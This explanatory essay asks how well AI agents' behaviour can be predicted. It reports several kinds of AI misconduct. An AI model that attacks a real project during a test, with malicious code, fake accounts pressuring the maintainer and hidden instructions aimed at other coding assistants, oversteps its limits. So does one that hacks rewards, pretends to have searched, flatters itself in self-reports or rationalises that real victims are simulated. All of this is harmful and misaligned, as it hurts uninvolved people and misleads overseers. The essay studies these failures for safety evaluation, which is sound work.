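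One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the network internally computes its reply and then the property it was asked about. This would save little work for a short reply, since anyone can find the second character by running the model for a token or two. It could save much more for a long reply, but the models failed on tasks such as predicting properties of a story they would write, as the limit on sequential steps would lead us to expect. Dong and colleagues found a related gap when they asked models to estimate the length of their replies. The estimates of models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and those of most instruction-trained models were only slightly better. Probes on the same models predicted the lengths far more accurately.

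The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later evidence on self-prediction as mixed. It cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model can also report its preferences accurately without examining how it makes a choice, because the training that gave it those preferences may also have stored a description it can repeat.

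In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much broader test. They used nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning, and nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user objects, for each exam subject. They then correlated different forecasts with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship.

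| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
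| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact questions improves its forecasts, but asking it specifically about itself doesn't. Asking about itself mainly made the forecasts more flattering. When a high rate of some behavior would be harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behavior. Training a model on records of its behavior improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

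These results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and asked about short replies. But they are evidence against relying on a model's own account of what it would do in a new situation. The best method in the table requires running other models on the same questions, but not the model being predicted. It works when models behave alike, with a correlation of 0.89 for reward hacking. Models differ much more on one of two evaluations of whether agents break the rules they are given. There the method's correlation was −0.09, and no method scored above 0.24. Even the methods that used the exact questions had only the opening situation, and what the agent did later depended on a long interaction that had not yet happened.

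## Predicting what an agent will do over many steps

Someone with an exact copy of a model and unlimited computing power could still fail to predict what an AI agent built on it will do, because the agent's later actions depend on what websites, other software and people send back.

### What the environment adds

Suppose an agent tries to install a program and the installation fails. Its next command depends on the error message, which depends on the computer. If it then writes to the program's author for help, what it does next depends on the reply. Someone with a copy of the network can compute what the agent would do after any particular response, but there are too many possible sequences of responses to try them all. If each of 20 commands could return one of only three results, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences.

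When the environment is closed, a predictor can copy it too. For a coding agent that works only on files in an isolated folder, we can copy the folder and run everything in advance. Nobody can copy the open internet or the people on it, and letting the agent act on the real ones could cause the harm that the prediction is meant to prevent. Developers therefore replace parts of the environment with imitations. The digital bank Nubank, for example, tests its customer-service agents with made-up results from any tool that would change a record. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank can run 100 test trajectories in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls this way, but the tests can't show how the real systems behind the tools behave.

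In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much an inexact environment matters. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a model write the next reply in a test environment, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. The network and prompts were the same as in deployment, so any large difference from its real behavior had to come from the environment.

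This mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software used in the live service, which they have since corrected.

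Coding agents are harder to simulate because they may issue hundreds of commands that read or change files. Another model made up the results of these commands. A third model was then shown one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. But a realistic continuation can still be wrong. For example, a simulator can produce a plausible email from the program's author that differs from what the author would actually write.

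### Foreseeing the result without the moves

A predictor may be able to foresee the outcome of an agent's actions without foreseeing the actions themselves. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says he can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will win a game without knowing which moves he will make, because Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at chess. Similarly, if a friend drives us to the airport in an unfamiliar city, we can predict that we'll end up at the airport without knowing which turns the friend will take.

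Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* argues that as a program becomes more intelligent, we should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. It uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. If Deep Blue's programmers had been able to foresee all its moves, they could have played just as well themselves. They were much weaker players, so in building Deep Blue they had to give up foreseeing exactly what it would do, but they still knew that it would try to win.

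The argument about moves is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player can't foresee every move by thought alone. That player can still foresee some moves, such as the recapture of a queen, and can find the rest by running the program. The argument also doesn't show that Deep Blue is computationally irreducible. Irreducibility would limit every predictor, not just less skilled ones, and a program with a better search method might find the same moves with less work.

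We can predict an outcome from an agent's goal only if we know the goal and the agent is strong enough to reach it. Kasparov still wants to win when he plays an equally strong opponent, but we can't predict the winner from his goal. With an AI agent, the goal may also be uncertain. Developers know which task they assigned, but training may have produced other tendencies as well.

A correct prediction of the outcome may leave out what matters most. When a friend drives us to the airport, we can predict that we will arrive without knowing whether the friend will run a red light. In chess, any legal way of winning is acceptable, but an agent with internet access can complete its task by harmful means as well as harmless ones. To predict the harm, we have to know something about the steps the agent will take.

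### Time horizons and half-lives

Whether an AI agent will reach its goal is often uncertain, but its chance of success falls fairly regularly as tasks get longer. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. They measured each task's length by how long it took a human. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent, according to a curve fitted to its results. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the leading agents had been doubling about every seven months.

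Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would take. An agent's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the time horizon h as its half-life, so it would complete a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of one hour, it would complete a two-hour task 25 percent of the time and a four-hour task about 6 percent of the time. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

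The model also predicts that an 80 percent success rate requires a task 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon, or about 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. A 99 percent success rate would require a task about one-seventieth as long as the 50 percent horizon, or less than a minute.

The human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4 percent success. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, which understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different abilities.

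The model also fits later results for AI agents less well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Hamilton that added a second parameter, κ, so that the success rate is 2^(−(t/h)^κ). If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, these values give the following success rates:

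| Task length | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 1% | 9% |

The half-life model is therefore a reasonable guide near the horizon but can be far too pessimistic about long tasks. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all, and that the rate falls during a task.

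Zhao argues that a time-horizon curve can't establish this, for a reason Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 45 percent on one-hour tasks and 25 percent on four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 4 percent at four hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

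Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate the two explanations. If the agent has an even chance on every task of a certain length, two runs both succeed 25 percent of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never the others, two runs both succeed 50 percent of the time. In METR's data, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, an agent's runs on the same task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. So the result of an agent's earlier run helps predict its next run on the same task, even when the task's length is already known.

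An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty, and found that the failure rate rises during a task. This conclusion assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on arithmetic tasks in which a model starts with a digit and repeatedly multiplies by one given number and adds another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task.

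Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a similar test of gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect in both models. These models were doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But it shows why we can't safely predict performance on the first half of a long task from results on short ones.

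Zhao's figures also imply that a good start can be weak evidence of success. In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, fewer than a third of the 48-step runs that were still correct at the halfway point stayed correct to the end. One early mistake made failure certain, because a run counted as correct only if every step was right. Agents on real tasks can sometimes undo a mistake, so an early error may be less decisive for them. To track how the risk changes during a run, researchers have to record each step as well as the final result. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can end an episode at any of 20 steps, estimating the chance that an agent stops at each step if it hasn't already stopped.

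### How often a rare failure will occur

Success is common enough to measure on a few hundred tasks, but a serious failure may occur only once in thousands or millions of uses. Simulations by Williams and colleagues, using about 1.3 million conversations, can estimate moderately rare failures. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of those rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time.

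That correlation partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories. It was most useful when the new model behaved differently from the old one, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

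Each simulation covered only the next reply, so these results don't show how well the method would predict a long trajectory. Like any sampling method, it also tends to miss the rarest failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. It looks at the probability of failure for each prompt, called the elicitation probability, rather than counting how many prompts lead to the failure. This probability can be far too small to measure by counting, but if the failure is an exact piece of text, we can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the text's successive tokens, without waiting for the model to write it.

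The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the test. In a simplified example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁷ among 10 prompts, 10⁻⁶ among 100, and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000. If the pattern continues, the highest among a million prompts will be about 10⁻², so some user will send a prompt with about a 1 percent chance of causing the failure. The paper extrapolates using extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

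An extrapolation like this can go wrong if the most dangerous prompts don't follow the same pattern as the rest, or if people use the model differently after its release. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't test how well the distribution fits for each forecast or give margins of error. It suggests updating the forecast during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. The calculation is harder for an agent, because the probability of a harmful trajectory also depends on what the environment returns. Estimating rare failures from the weights, as ARC hopes to do, would have the same difficulty.

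### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

After a failure, researchers can go back to the moment before it and run the agent again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28.

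In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 out of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

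The replays were possible because, when the text of an agent's long task becomes too long, the surrounding program replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands. They also edited the summary in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Separately, they showed the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

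After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in every replay, including all 25 with 16 edits. Those 25 replays suggest that the true rate in this situation is probably above 89 percent. Predictions based on the model's answers would therefore usually have been wrong, although simply assuming that it would continue would have predicted its conduct very well.

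A direct instruction had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.)

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. All the questions asked the models to judge the situation rather than forecast their own conduct, so the replays don't directly test the kind of self-prediction discussed in the previous section.

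The models' chains of thought were not a reliable warning either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which it attacked contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers repeated the question after every turn in some replays, Mythos 5 gave the wrong answer more often as the task went on, though the evidence did not support that answer.

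The researchers suspect that training favored reasoning that lets the model finish its task, whether or not the conclusions are true. They had no access to training details, so their evidence is indirect. If they are right, the assigned goal was a better guide to the model's conduct than its stated view of the facts, much as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But knowing that the goal was to retrieve the data would not have let anyone predict that the model would attack a stranger's software project.

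The replay rates also apply only to one starting point, where the model had already chosen its target and prepared the attack. To see how often models get that far, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for not trying.

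| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
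| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays but almost never started one here. How often a model takes a harmful action in one situation can therefore be a very poor predictor of how often it takes the same action in another. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attempt one in an exercise where the attack is easier.

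Some models also recognized that they were in a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent result hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. Starting from real conversations can reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similarly small share of simulated ones. AISI's exercises did not start from real conversations, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer Anthropic models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognized the test.
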